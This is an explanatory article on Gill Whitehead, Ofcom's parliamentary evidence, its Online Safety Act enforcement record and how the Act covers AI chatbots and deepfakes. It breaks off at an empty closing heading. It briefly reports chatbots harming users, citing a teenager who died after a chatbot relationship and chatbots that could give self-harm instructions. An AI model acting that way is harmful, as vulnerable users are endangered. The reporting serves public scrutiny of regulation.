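# Gill Whitehead and Ofcom's evidence to Parliament on online safety and AI

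## Whitehead's posts and who spoke for Ofcom in Parliament

Gill Whitehead is a British media and technology executive who worked in digital regulation from November 2021 to September 2024. She first ran the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body through which four UK regulators coordinate their work on online services. She then led the online safety group at Ofcom, the communications regulator, while Parliament passed the Online Safety Act and Ofcom began to put it into effect. The Act places safety duties on certain online services, and Ofcom enforces them. Committees of MPs and peers questioned Ofcom repeatedly in those years, sometimes about artificial intelligence. No known transcript lists Whitehead as a witness. At eight sessions from the period, the listed witnesses for Ofcom were other people, most often its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes.

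UK Parliament's *Ofcom* page lists 48 job titles under which people have given evidence for the regulator, some of them variants of one another. Eleven begin with "Group Director", Whitehead's rank, and cover networks, strategy and research, broadcasting and content, but none covers online safety. Seniority alone therefore did not stop group directors from giving evidence. The full list of witness positions from UK Parliament, as it stood in June 2026, shows 17 transcripts for Ofcom's chief executives under three versions of the title, but has no entry for Whitehead or her successors as group director of online safety.

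The list is incomplete, so it cannot prove that Whitehead never testified. Its only entry under the forum's full name is for a "Chair", although Kate Jones, who followed Whitehead as the forum's chief executive, gave evidence to MPs in October 2023. Some records also lack names. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2024), for a meeting on 13 May 2024, has "No witness name given" twice. Parliament also keeps pages for individual witnesses, but none for Whitehead has surfaced. One such page, UK Parliament's *Sir Ian Cheshire*, dates two appearances by the man the government chose in 2026 as its preferred chair of Ofcom. The record is still growing, as a Lords inquiry into the Act began hearing witnesses on 1 September 2026. UK Parliament has published the inquiry's first session, and a former head of online safety at Ofcom would be an obvious witness.

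### The regulators' forum

Whitehead came to regulation from Google, where she spent four years as a senior director leading teams in market insights and in client solutions and analytics, according to *Gill Whitehead*, a profile by Informa, the events and publishing company on whose board she sits. She had earlier worked at Channel Four and BBC Worldwide. She became the DRCF's first chief executive on 15 November 2021, according to ITPro's *Former Google director Gill Whitehead appointed CEO of UK digital regulator forum*.

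The forum was then little more than a year old. Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, formed it in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. The three founders already worked together, but they wrote in DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* that online platforms "require an even greater level of regulatory cooperation". For example, if a social network starts checking its users' ages, Ofcom is concerned with whether the check protects children, and the ICO with what happens to the personal data. The forum's staff was small. Ofcom's share of it in 2022–23 was four full-time posts, according to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

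When Whitehead started, there was already a debate about whether this was enough. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had proposed a new coordinating body, a "Digital Authority", in March 2019, and was looking at the question again in autumn 2021. It heard from the regulators on 2 November, thirteen days before she started. The transcript, Communications and Digital Committee's *Digital regulation* (2021), lists Kate Davies, Ofcom's public policy director, as Ofcom's witness.

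The committee reported in December. According to the law firm Wiggin's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes follow-up report*, it called the DRCF "a small step" in the right direction but judged the existing systems neither rigorous nor accountable enough to deal with gaps and overlaps between regulators. The peers argued that the forum had no robust way to handle conflicts between regulators' aims. Research Live's *Lords committee calls for greater digital regulation* reported that they wanted an independent chair, answerable to Parliament, and a new committee of MPs and peers. The peers also wanted the forum to have a statutory basis, so that coordination would no longer depend on the regulators' goodwill.

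Peers debated the report on 21 July 2022. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who by then chaired the committee, opened by saying that fast-changing technology would require regulation to rest more on principles, and that Parliament would have to oversee the regulators more closely in return. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022) quotes her as calling greater parliamentary accountability "an equal necessity". Her reasoning is sound, because a law written as principles leaves the regulator to decide what they mean in practice, and somebody has to check those decisions.

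According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, Lord Clement-Jones said much regulation was on its way, citing a draft digital competition bill due that autumn, a data protection bill published the same week and a government statement on AI policy, but he thought the UK was lagging behind the EU. Lord Vaizey of Didcot said joined-up regulation was as hard to achieve as joined-up government in Whitehall, where departments work in silos and only the Cabinet or the Cabinet Office pulls them together. He welcomed the forum for attempting it and praised its chief executive, the post Whitehead then held, but noted that the forum had no board.

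The government kept the forum voluntary. Chris Philp, the technology minister, had explained why to the committee on 23 November 2021, in a session published by UK Parliament. Ministers did not want "a fixed regulatory architecture that may become out of date" if the digital landscape changed. They preferred to stay flexible, and pointed to the DRCF as the means of coordination. In the July debate the minister replying for the government spoke of steady momentum. The Online Safety Bill had gone to Parliament in March, and that month the Secretary of State had sent the forum the government's priorities, including better horizon scanning (early warning of new technologies and risks). That reply is also in Parallel Parliament.

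Philp's objection has some force against writing the forum's membership and powers into law, since statutes are slow to amend. It is much weaker against an independent chair or a joint committee of MPs and peers, because neither would have required fixing which regulators belonged to the forum or what they did there.

The forum's chair continued to come from one of its members. The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2022) shows that Dawes attended the committee's 1 February 2022 session on competition policy as both Ofcom's chief executive and chair of the DRCF. Whitehead had by then been running the forum for eleven weeks.

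### The Ofcom post and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom (2022) announced on 30 November that Whitehead would become its first group director for online safety, reporting to Dawes. In Land Mobile's *Former Google manager to lead Ofcom's new online safety team*, Dawes called her "a terrific appointment" and thanked Kevin Bakhurst, the group director for broadcasting and online content, for leading the preparations until then. Whitehead formally took over in April 2023, when Ofcom set up the new group, according to Deloitte's *Group Director, Online Safety, Ofcom*. On 4 April, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) named Kate Jones to succeed Whitehead as its head, in *Kate Jones appointed new head of Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (2023).

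Ofcom had expected the Bill to become law that spring, but it received royal assent only in late October. Whitehead therefore spent roughly her first six months leading a group preparing to use powers it did not yet have.

The Act regulates user-to-user services, where people can encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. These include social networks, video-sharing sites, messaging apps and many online games. The Act also covers search engines and sites that publish their own pornography. User-to-user and search services must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on them and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Where children are likely to use a service, its provider must also protect them from some material that is legal for adults to see, such as content that encourages self-harm. Pornography sites must check that their users are adults,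 and the largest platforms have extra duties, including reporting on how they keep users safe. Parliament wrote most of these duties in general terms and left the detail to Ofcom's codes of practice, which list measures a service can take. A service that adopts these measures counts as having met the duty. It may use other measures, but must be able to show that they meet the duty.

Whitehead spent the rest of her time in the post drafting and consulting on those codes, and left before any of them took effect. The minutes of Ofcom's board meeting on 17 July 2024 (Ofcom, 2024) record that she would step down in mid-September to become a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, a research department of Oxford University. The minutes contain no other reason for her departure. She was to keep chairing the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, where regulators from several countries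 compare approaches, until the end of the year. That may be why Informa dates her Ofcom job to "late 2024", although FOSI's *Gill Whitehead*, a profile written while she still chaired the network, describes the Ofcom post as a former role. Lindsey Fussell, who ran Ofcom's networks and communications group, filled in, and on 5 December 2024 Ofcom (2024) named Oliver Griffiths, head of the Trade Remedies Authority, as the permanent replacement.

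### The witnesses

Parliament questions regulators mostly through select committees, which are groups of MPs, peers or both that run inquiries and publish reports. A committee gathers written evidence, submitted by people and organisations, and oral evidence, which witnesses give in person and Parliament publishes as a transcript. A transcript is called corrected once the witnesses have had the chance to fix errors in the record of what they said, and an uncorrected one carries a warning that they have not. Regulators also write to committees between inquiries. In *Online Safety*, a letter of 17 October 2024, Dawes (2024) updated two committee chairs and the chair of an informal parliamentary group on how Ofcom was implementing the Act.

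Committees decide whom to hear. When a committee wants a regulator's view but not a particular person's, its staff usually agree on a witness with the regulator, and the choice tends to depend on the subject. For a session on how a body is run, the witnesses tend to be its most senior people. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public money is well spent, expects to hear from the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for a body's spending. At Ofcom, that is the chief executive. A narrower inquiry may hear from the official who handles the policy.

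Ofcom's appearances while Whitehead held her two posts follow this pattern fairly closely. In May 2022, Bakhurst and Richard Wronka, a director for online harms, spoke for Ofcom to the committee of MPs examining the Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)* (2022). Dawes was the only witness at the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2023), held weeks before Whitehead moved to Ofcom. After that move, Dawes took the main sessions. Dawes appeared beside Ofcom's chair, Lord Grade, at the Communications and Digital Committee's *Ofcom leadership* (2023). She also gave evidence at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), held the day before the Act received royal assent, and at the Public Accounts Committee's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023). Other officials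 gave evidence on children's screen time on 12 March 2024, according to FE News' *Ofcom and Schools Minister quizzed on Online Safety Act*, and to the joint committee on national security six days later.

| Date | Committee | Who spoke for Ofcom | Whitehead's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2022 | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee | Melanie Dawes, also as chair of the DRCF | Chief executive, DRCF |
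| 24 May 2022 | Commons committee on the Online Safety Bill | Kevin Bakhurst, Richard Wronka | Chief executive, DRCF |
| 14 March 2023 | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee | Melanie Dawes | About to join Ofcom |
| 11 July 2023 | Communications and Digital Committee (Lords) | Melanie Dawes, Lord Grade | Group director, Ofcom |
| 25 October 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Melanie Dawes (Kate Jones for the DRCF) | Group director, Ofcom |
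| 6 December 2023 | Public Accounts Committee | Melanie Dawes, Jessica Smith | Group director, Ofcom |
| 12 March 2024 | Commons Education Committee | Mark Bunting, Yih-Choung Teh | Group director, Ofcom |
| 18 March 2024 | Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | Jessica Zucker | Group director, Ofcom |

Whitehead's absence is most noticeable at the October 2023 session, because both organisations she had worked for were represented. MPs first questioned Dawes and Will Hayter of the CMA. The second panel included the Information Commissioner, an executive from the Financial Conduct Authority, and Jones, Whitehead's successor as the forum's chief executive. Jones's appearance, six months after Whitehead left the job, shows that the holder of that post could appear before a select committee.

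Some of the people who did testify came from the group Whitehead led. Ofcom said when it hired Almudena Lara that the group included the unit that develops online safety policy, and by 2025 Zucker was introducing herself to MPs as its policy development director. Zucker's and Bunting's testimony is good evidence of what Ofcom thought while Whitehead ran the group, but it does not show how Whitehead would have put it or whether she agreed with all of it.

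Her departure did not change who spoke for Ofcom in Parliament. Dawes and Bunting appeared before the Lords committee in October 2025, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Ofcom leadership* (2025), and Andrew Breeze, the director for online safety technology policy, answered for Ofcom in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). In September 2025 Ofcom sent Zucker, Lara and Bunting to a cross-party conference on the security of MPs and candidates, chaired by the Speaker of the Commons, Sir Lindsay Hoyle. In the transcript, the Speaker's Conference's *Speakers Conference on the security of candidates, MPs and elections* (2025), Hoyle asked how senior they were. Bunting explained that they reported to Griffiths, who held Whitehead's old job, and through him to Dawes. Beyond the Vote also includes this exchange.

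## Ofcom's powers and readiness, as put to MPs and peers

MPs and peers repeatedly asked Ofcom's witnesses what the regulator could do to a company that ignored the Online Safety Act, and how soon it could start. The Act fixed Ofcom's powers, so they stayed much the same from 2023 to 2026, but the dates when Ofcom could start using them changed. By autumn 2026, peers were also asking how many of Ofcom's fines had been paid.

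### From information requests to court orders

Ofcom often begins enforcement with a legally binding request for data or documents. Dawes told committee chairs in a letter on 26 March 2024 that Ofcom had held this power since January. A company that ignores a request breaks the law, and Ofcom can fine it without first proving that its site is unsafe. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request. The next day Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told Dawes that 4chan's lawyer had reportedly said it would pay "When pigs fly".

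Ofcom can also demand a service's risk assessment and challenge it. Bunting told the Speaker's Conference in September 2025 that Ofcom had gathered about 70 assessments from the services it thought most dangerous to people in the UK. Dawes told peers a month later that some big companies had rated their risks far too low, and that Ofcom had sent assessments back.

If Ofcom suspects a breach, it can open an investigation. It must give the company its provisional findings and consider the reply before deciding. It can then fine the company, order it to fix specific problems, or do both.

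Schedule 13 to the Act sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying revenue is the income that counts under the Act's rules, which may be less than total turnover. Ten percent is the larger amount once this revenue passes £180 million. Ofcom could therefore fine a company with £5 billion of qualifying revenue up to £500 million, and a site with £2 million up to £18 million.

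Ofcom's witnesses usually describe the maximum fine only as a percentage of revenue. Dawes told the Public Accounts Committee in December 2023 that fines could reach 10% of global revenues, and Griffiths gave peers the same percentage in 2026. That is the limit for the largest companies, but the £18 million limit probably applies to most of the companies Ofcom has fined so far, which are small. Dawes also said Ofcom would reserve a 10% fine for the most exceptional cases, where a company persistently refused to engage and the public faced a serious risk. Companies can challenge a fine in court, and Ofcom usually reduces the fine for those that accept it.

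The last resort is a court order, which Ofcom calls a business disruption measure. One kind cuts off a service's UK income, for example by making payment or advertising companies stop dealing with it, and another blocks access from the UK. Bunting told the Speaker's Conference that this was "an important shot in our locker", but "currently unproven".

In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to Baroness Keeley a year later, Griffiths (2026) explained why the orders are hard to get. Ofcom can apply only while a breach continues, so it cannot seek an order against a site that has blocked UK visitors or shut down, even if the owner could easily reopen it. An unpaid fine is not enough on its own to get an order. An interim order, meant for urgent cases, requires nearly as much evidence as a full one.

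A site can end Ofcom's route to court by blocking UK users, and its owner can still leave the fine unpaid. Dawes had told peers in 2025 that such blocking was "another significant protection", which is true in the short run. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek court orders before a site returns, or over an unpaid fine alone. He also suggested a lower threshold for interim orders, clearer rules for extending an order to copies of a blocked site, and a new power, with safeguards, for Ofcom itself to order urgent action.

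### Ready to consult

In the 2023 sessions, "ready" could mean either that Ofcom had the staff, money and data for the job or that it could enforce the safety duties. Ofcom could be ready in the first sense but not the second, because the duties would bind companies only after it had consulted on its codes, revised them and sent them to the Secretary of State, who then had to lay them before Parliament.

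On 11 July 2023, with the Bill still in the Lords, Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill asked whether Ofcom could deliver the regime on time. Dawes told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom was "absolutely ready" to consult on illegal harms as soon as the Bill became law, and that the consultations on protecting children would follow six months later. Lord Grade said the government had funded Ofcom in advance so that it could recruit the expertise it needed.

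Dawes and Grade were both more guarded about results. Peers had voted the night before for the Bill to treat a service's features, as well as its content, as possible sources of harm to children. Dawes agreed that features could be dangerous, since private messages let adult strangers contact children, but wanted the law to call them risks rather than harms. She warned that otherwise new legal complexity could affect the timetable for the children's duties. Grade thought the greatest risk was "managing people's expectations". He said Ofcom would not "flick a switch" and make all the harm disappear, and its decisions would have to survive legal challenges from rich technology companies.

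The proposed joint committee on digital regulation came up again in the same session. Grade said that whether to create one was for Parliament to decide, but both witnesses said they would be happy to work with it.

### The Public Accounts Committee's questions

By 6 December 2023 the Act was law and Ofcom had published its first consultations, so the Public Accounts Committee could ask about costs and dates. Dawes appeared with Jessica Smith, Ofcom's principal for online safety, and two officials from the technology department. Ben Lake said more than 100,000 services were in scope. Ofcom was directly supervising about 40 of them.

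Dawes said Ofcom had started with a team of no more than 20 or 30 people. Its whole workforce, about 950 before the expansion, would probably reach 1,500. The online safety budget for the following year was £63 million, "a little bit shorter than we had hoped". Companies would eventually bear the cost, but Smith said they would not start paying fees until 2026–27, and that Ofcom would begin recovering its set-up costs a year later, which could take another three to five years.

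Ofcom also had to produce more than 50 codes, guidance notes and other documents, and the first illegal harms package alone ran to 1,800 pages. Dawes said protections against illegal content and for children would be in place within 18 months of royal assent, by the end of April 2025. The illegal harms codes could come sooner, within about 12 months, if the consultation did not lead to major changes. Smith expected a register of the largest services by the end of 2024.

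Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown pressed the witnesses on small foreign sites that one or two people could run and move at will. Dawes said Ofcom would find risky services through automated analysis and warnings from police and child protection groups. But she conceded that tackling very small American websites "will not be easy". Clifton-Brown then raised a suicide forum that the BBC and others had exposed. Smith said Ofcom had contacted the site, which then announced that it was blocking UK users. Ofcom could not yet use its enforcement powers against it.

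Clifton-Brown also predicted that the public would be disappointed. A viewer can complain to Ofcom about a television programme and get a ruling, but the Act gives Ofcom no power to rule on a single post. Dawes said the volume of posts made that impossible, because Facebook alone would have moderated hundreds of thousands of items since the hearing began. Smith said complaints would still help Ofcom spot problems, and that approved organisations would be able to bring "super-complaints" about wider failings. Dame Meg Hillier, the chair, worried that people would feel their reports had gone into "a big black hole". Dawes had no system for telling people what became of their complaints and said the point had given her something to think about.

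Jonathan Djanogly asked whether companies might see Ofcom as too lenient in the meantime. Lake summed up Ofcom's message to them as "Do it now, or we will punish you", and Dawes agreed. Her best evidence that this could work came from older, narrower rules for video-sharing platforms, in force since November 2020. OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, had introduced age estimation in less than two years, while smaller sites needed a formal compliance programme. The example supported her case for dialogue, but it also suggested that change would take years even after the duties became enforceable. Hillier expected to be "in the foothills" at the end of the next Parliament.

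### The timetable in practice

Dawes was slightly more cautious in her letter of March 2024. She wrote that Ofcom was still on track for the April 2025 deadline, but that she now expected the first codes to be in force by "early 2025". She put the number of supervised services at around 30, rather than 40. She also admitted a trade-off between speed and ideal policymaking. Ofcom had drafted its first proposals before it could compel companies to hand over evidence, so it had relied on published sources, its own research and whatever companies chose to share. It planned to expand the codes as it learned more.

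| What Ofcom told Parliament | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal harms consultation as soon as the Bill became law | Communications and Digital Committee, July 2023 | Published on 9 November 2023, two weeks after royal assent |
| Children's consultation six months after royal assent | Communications and Digital Committee, July 2023 | Published in May 2024 |
| Illegal harms codes in about 12 months | Public Accounts Committee, December 2023 | Duties took effect on 17 March 2025 |
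| Children's protections in place by the end of April 2025 | Public Accounts Committee, December 2023 | Ofcom finished the codes in April; duties took effect on 25 July 2025 |
| Register of the largest services by the end of 2024 | Public Accounts Committee, December 2023 | Still unfinished in September 2025 |

Ofcom did well on the work it controlled. It consulted almost immediately and finished the children's codes within the 18 months Parliament had allowed. But companies did not have to follow the codes for another three months, and a parent who heard "in place by April" would reasonably have expected them to apply by then. The register fell furthest behind schedule. Hillier had warned in 2023 that an election could delay the regulations the register depended on, and Smith accepted the risk. In October 2025 Dawes was still listing work on the register among Ofcom's tasks for the next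 two years.

### Fines, age checks and the argument over results

Age checks on pornography are Ofcom's best example of success. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) opened that January, and the wider duty to protect children followed in July. Dawes told the Communications and Digital Committee in October that more pornography sites had introduced checks than Ofcom had expected. She credited enforcement and guidance that let companies choose their own method. Some small file-sharing services had also started comparing uploads with known images of child sexual abuse.

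Peers were not sure the age checks would work. In a survey taken before the new checks began, about one in ten children used a virtual private network (VPN), which can avoid a British age check by making a user appear to be in another country. Because of its timing, the survey could not show that children had turned to VPNs to avoid the new checks. Dawes pointed out that VPNs are legal and have ordinary uses, and Bunting said overall use had fallen from a peak of about 1.5 million after the July rules. Baroness Keeley said the committee would not accept any level of use that let children reach pornography.

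The broader complaint was that Ofcom moved too slowly. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge said the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, had described its approach as "slow and reactive". Dawes disagreed, saying the codes demanded a great deal even of the biggest platforms and that Ofcom was already consulting on additions. When Baroness Fleet raised the same criticism, Dawes was less defensive and said, "Nothing is fast enough; I feel that quite often."

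Lord Knight of Weymouth asked about a flaw that acting faster would not fix. A service that follows the codes counts as complying even if children still come to harm. Dawes replied that Parliament had chosen this "safe harbour" and had also told Ofcom to make its codes specific. That is a fair defence of the design, but Ofcom is still responsible for closing gaps in the codes when it finds them, as Dawes acknowledged.

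The Lords committee opened a full inquiry in July 2026, citing evidence that the Act was "not working as well as it should", according to *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny* (Figueiredo, 2026). Its first witness was Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England. In the uncorrected transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (Communications and Digital Committee, 2026), she welcomed the Act and Ofcom's work on pornography, but said children thought the law had made "absolutely no difference". Her main frustration was with how Ofcom had used its powers, and she wanted "some big fines".

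De Souza also said that Ofcom had refused to show her the companies' risk assessments and would try to stop her using her own legal powers to get them. Ofcom's witnesses had cited tougher scrutiny of those documents as evidence of progress. This was one of Ofcom's better arguments, but it is weaker because even the official responsible for promoting children's interests could not check the claim.

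Griffiths, Bunting and Suzanne Cater, the enforcement director, gave evidence for Ofcom two weeks later, on 15 September, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's notice for the session, *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Peers asked how many fines companies had paid. Griffiths replied in his October letter that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

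Griffiths said Ofcom had started with small, risky services, most of them abroad. Where a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. Elsewhere, it may have to trace the owners through foreign agencies and hope that a local court recognises a British judgment. He expected larger companies to be more likely to pay. That is plausible, but Clifton-Brown had asked in 2023 about the small foreign sites.

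A site may add age checks even while it disputes or ignores a fine. On 4 September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and announced that the provider had by then introduced checks. Ofcom was also turning to better-known companies. That month, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, the provider of Pornhub, and in October Ofcom (2026) reported that X had submitted its first quarterly account of how it handles users' reports of suspected hate and terror content.

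Ministers were also losing patience. At the end of September, Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State, said there was "really a problem" with Ofcom's ability to enforce the rules (Koopman, 2026, *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*).

Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's new chair, gave the fullest defence of the regulator to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October. He said Ofcom had 450 people working on online safety but had needed to write the codes before it could enforce them. He thought the companies were taking Ofcom seriously, since Meta, TikTok and X had 50 lawyers in court against it that week. He wanted more resources and might ask the government for more powers. He asked MPs to judge Ofcom by whether people were better protected rather than by its fines or days in court.

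By that measure, the early evidence was poor. On 3 November Baroness Keeley opened another session of the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), by citing Ofcom research that had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Nine months is a short time to change how large platforms work, and Dawes had warned MPs in 2023 that companies would take time to adapt. But she had also told peers in 2025 that people's experience online was probably the most important measure.

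## What Ofcom told committees about AI-generated content

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can act on AI-generated content only if it appears on a kind of service that the Act regulates and, for most duties, only if it is illegal or harmful to children. Ofcom's witnesses called this approach technology-neutral and presented it to committees as a strength. It mostly is a strength for fake images and recordings that people post on social networks. The Act fits chatbots much less well, and Ofcom was slow to tell Parliament which of them it could not regulate.

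### When the Act covers AI output

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), a service that lets users share content with one another is a user-to-user service, even if nobody has shared anything yet. Under section 55, content is user-generated if a user creates, uploads or shares it on the service and another user may encounter it. This includes content the user makes with "software or an automated tool". Emails, text messages and live one-to-one calls are among the exceptions. A bot can also count as a user, but only if it interacts with user-generated content and the service's provider does not control it.

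Ofcom explained how it read these definitions in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* on 8 November 2024. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot, and users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of two dead British children, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom wrote that a site is a user-to-user service if several people can talk to a chatbot there together, or if people can build chatbots there for others to use. Ofcom said it counts whatever those user-built chatbots produce as user-generated content. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads section 55 similarly in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, arguing that what matters is whether a user applies the tool, not who controls it.

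Under section 229 of the Act (*Part 12 Interpretation and final provisions*, 2024), an AI tool is a search service if it lets people search more than one website or database, but not if it searches only one. In the open letter, Ofcom applied this definition to chatbots that fetch live results from the web and to tools that change how an existing search engine delivers its results.

Under section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the pornography duties cover pornographic images, video and audio that a provider's tool generates from a user's prompt, even if only that user sees the result. They do not cover text alone. Since 17 January 2025, the provider has had to use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally reach such material. Ofcom has investigated a companion chatbot under this duty, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom investigates AI companion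 chatbot service*. The provider, Novi, had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK.

Ofcom explains in its *Overview of regulated services* that a service that fits more than one of these categories must meet the duties of each. A chatbot that fits none of them is outside the Act. In *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025), Ofcom described such a chatbot as one that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

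### Four cases

A fake recording of a politician posted on a social network is user-generated content, whether or not AI made it. But the network's duties apply only if the recording is illegal or falls within the Act's list of content harmful to children. It might be illegal if a foreign state was behind it, or if the sender knew it was false and meant it to cause harm. A fake that merely misleads adults is usually lawful. The largest networks will also have to enforce their own rules consistently, including any on disinformation, but in April 2025 Ofcom had not yet consulted on that duty.

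Whether the Act covers a chatbot's advice to a lone user on self-harm depends on who built the chatbot and what else it can do. The Act does not cover the reply if the company running the service built the chatbot, nobody else can see the conversation, and the chatbot does not search the web or generate pornography. If another user built the chatbot and added it to a public library, the same reply is user-generated content and the service has duties over it. The advice could be identical and the user may not know which kind of chatbot gave it, so it is hard to see a safety reason for treating the two differently.

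Popular chatbots are even harder to classify, because many can search the web for some answers and rely on their training for others. The regulatory news service MLex reported that Ofcom had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, and that Bunting had called the regulator's approach "case by case".

A tool that makes sexual images of real people must check its users' ages if the images count as pornography. This protects children who might use the tool, but not the person in the picture. If users can share the images with one another through the tool, or someone posts one on a social network, the service where they are shared must also deal with intimate image abuse, a priority offence under the Act. An app that lets an adult make such images in private could therefore satisfy the Act with a good age check, even if making them is a crime.

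AI summaries of web results are the most straightforward case. A tool that draws on several sites is a search service, with the usual duties on illegal content and children's safety, but one that summarises a single site is not. Ofcom's example of a search service was a tool that answers a health question using advice websites and patient forums.

After 2024, the main changes for these cases were that the duties came into force and that Ofcom was more open about chatbots.

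| Case | Position in 2023 and 2024 | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a politician on a social network | Within the Act if illegal or harmful to children, but the duties were not yet in force | Same test, with the illegal content duties in force since March 2025 |
| Company's own chatbot advising a lone user | Dawes suggested in 2023 that Ofcom could act; the 2024 open letter listed only the types within the Act | Outside the Act, unless the chatbot searches several sites or can make pornography |
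| Tool that makes sexual images of real people | Age checks in the Act but not yet in force | Age checks in force since January 2025; services where people share the images must also tackle intimate image abuse |
| AI summary of several websites | A search service, as Ofcom confirmed in November 2024 | Same answer, with the duties in force |

### Evidence in 2023 and 2024

Ofcom sent written evidence to the Lords inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 5 September 2023, seven weeks before the Act became law. Ofcom (2023) told peers that it had no single power over AI, but regulated services whatever technology they used. It expected the new law to help with "many of the online safety risks posed by GenAI", provided the AI was part of a user-to-user, search or pornography service. Its example, a user uploading something they made with an AI tool,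 is the easiest case for the Act.

The same document shows that Ofcom already knew there might be gaps. It warned that chatbots could give people instructions for self-harm. It was also talking to AI companies, partly to find out which services "may not be in scope". A YouGov survey for Ofcom found that 63% of internet users under 25 had tried a generative AI tool, and chatting was one of the most popular uses. But Ofcom said there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether these tools were increasing the amount of harmful material online.

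Dawes sounded more confident about chatbots on 25 October, the day before royal assent. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Katherine Fletcher asked for a layman's example of AI that the new law would let Ofcom regulate. Dawes chose a chatbot on a social media feed, and said a company that added one would have to assess the risks and share the assessment with Ofcom. Fletcher then asked whether Ofcom could impose a sanction if a BBC News chatbot recommended a banned terrorist group's homepage. Dawes said yes, then turned to what social media platforms would have to do.

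Under Ofcom's later reading of the Act, that answer was too broad. A news site's own chatbot would fall outside the Act if it only talked to individual readers and did not search beyond the site. MPs who heard the exchange would reasonably have concluded that the Act covered chatbots in general.

Dawes was much more careful about deepfakes. Greg Clark, the chair, asked whether Ofcom would be responsible for the millions of people who could make them. Dawes said Ofcom could deal with broadcasters, and would oversee what platforms did about foreign interference in elections, but had no wider remit over disinformation. Fletcher brought up a recent fake recording of Keir Starmer and asked whether anyone in the country could order social media companies to take it down. Dawes answered "No" and warned that Ofcom's new tools would not be ready before the next general election.

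Clark asked why Ofcom had then endorsed the government's plan to set principles for AI without putting them into law. Dawes replied that putting them into law would not solve the problem of deepfakes, because a regulator would still need specific new duties. That was a fair answer, but Clark had also asked Ofcom to name the gaps while there was time to legislate, and Dawes said it was for Parliament to decide whether to regulate disinformation.

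On 18 March 2024, months before the election, Zucker told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that if someone posted a deepfake on a service Ofcom regulated, "that content is regulated by the Online Safety Act" (*Oral evidence*, 2024). Her examples were sexual images shared without consent, pornography and harassment. Her statement was easy to misread, since a deepfake of a politician may involve none of these. Later in the session, she said the Act did not specifically list disinformation among the harms platforms must address.

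Lord Butler of Brockwell had mentioned fakes of Joe Biden, Sadiq Khan and Starmer. He asked whether Ofcom could meet the challenge before polling day. Zucker expected Ofcom's powers to come fully into force at the end of the year. Until then, Ofcom could use its older duty to promote media literacy, and it was planning a campaign to help new voters aged 18 to 24 spot disinformation. Lord Butler thought "we are a bit late to the game", though he did not blame Zucker.

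Viscount Stansgate asked what Ofcom would do if broadcasters asked it during a campaign whether a clip was real. Zucker said her team would not assess individual items, because the Act was about companies' systems and processes. Liam Byrne compared the Act with workplace safety law, under which nobody would judge a company's procedures without also looking at its accidents, and asked how Ofcom could judge platforms without looking at content. Zucker said her job was to implement the Act as it stood. She might have answered that Ofcom can study what users see without ruling on individual posts. Dawes had told MPs five months earlier that Ofcom would start from what was harming people online.

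Clark, attending as a guest, also established that Ofcom had not yet set up the expert committee on disinformation that the Act required. A minister had promised the previous October to help speed this up. Zucker explained that Parliament had told Ofcom to put the most severe harms first. In April 2025, after the election, Ofcom announced the committee's members and told MPs about deepfakes from the campaign, including a fake recording in which Wes Streeting seemed to insult a fellow candidate, Diane Abbott.

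Whitehead made none of these statements herself. Ofcom submitted the Lords evidence as an organisation, and her interim successor, Fussell, signed the open letter on chatbots.

### Evidence in 2025 and 2026

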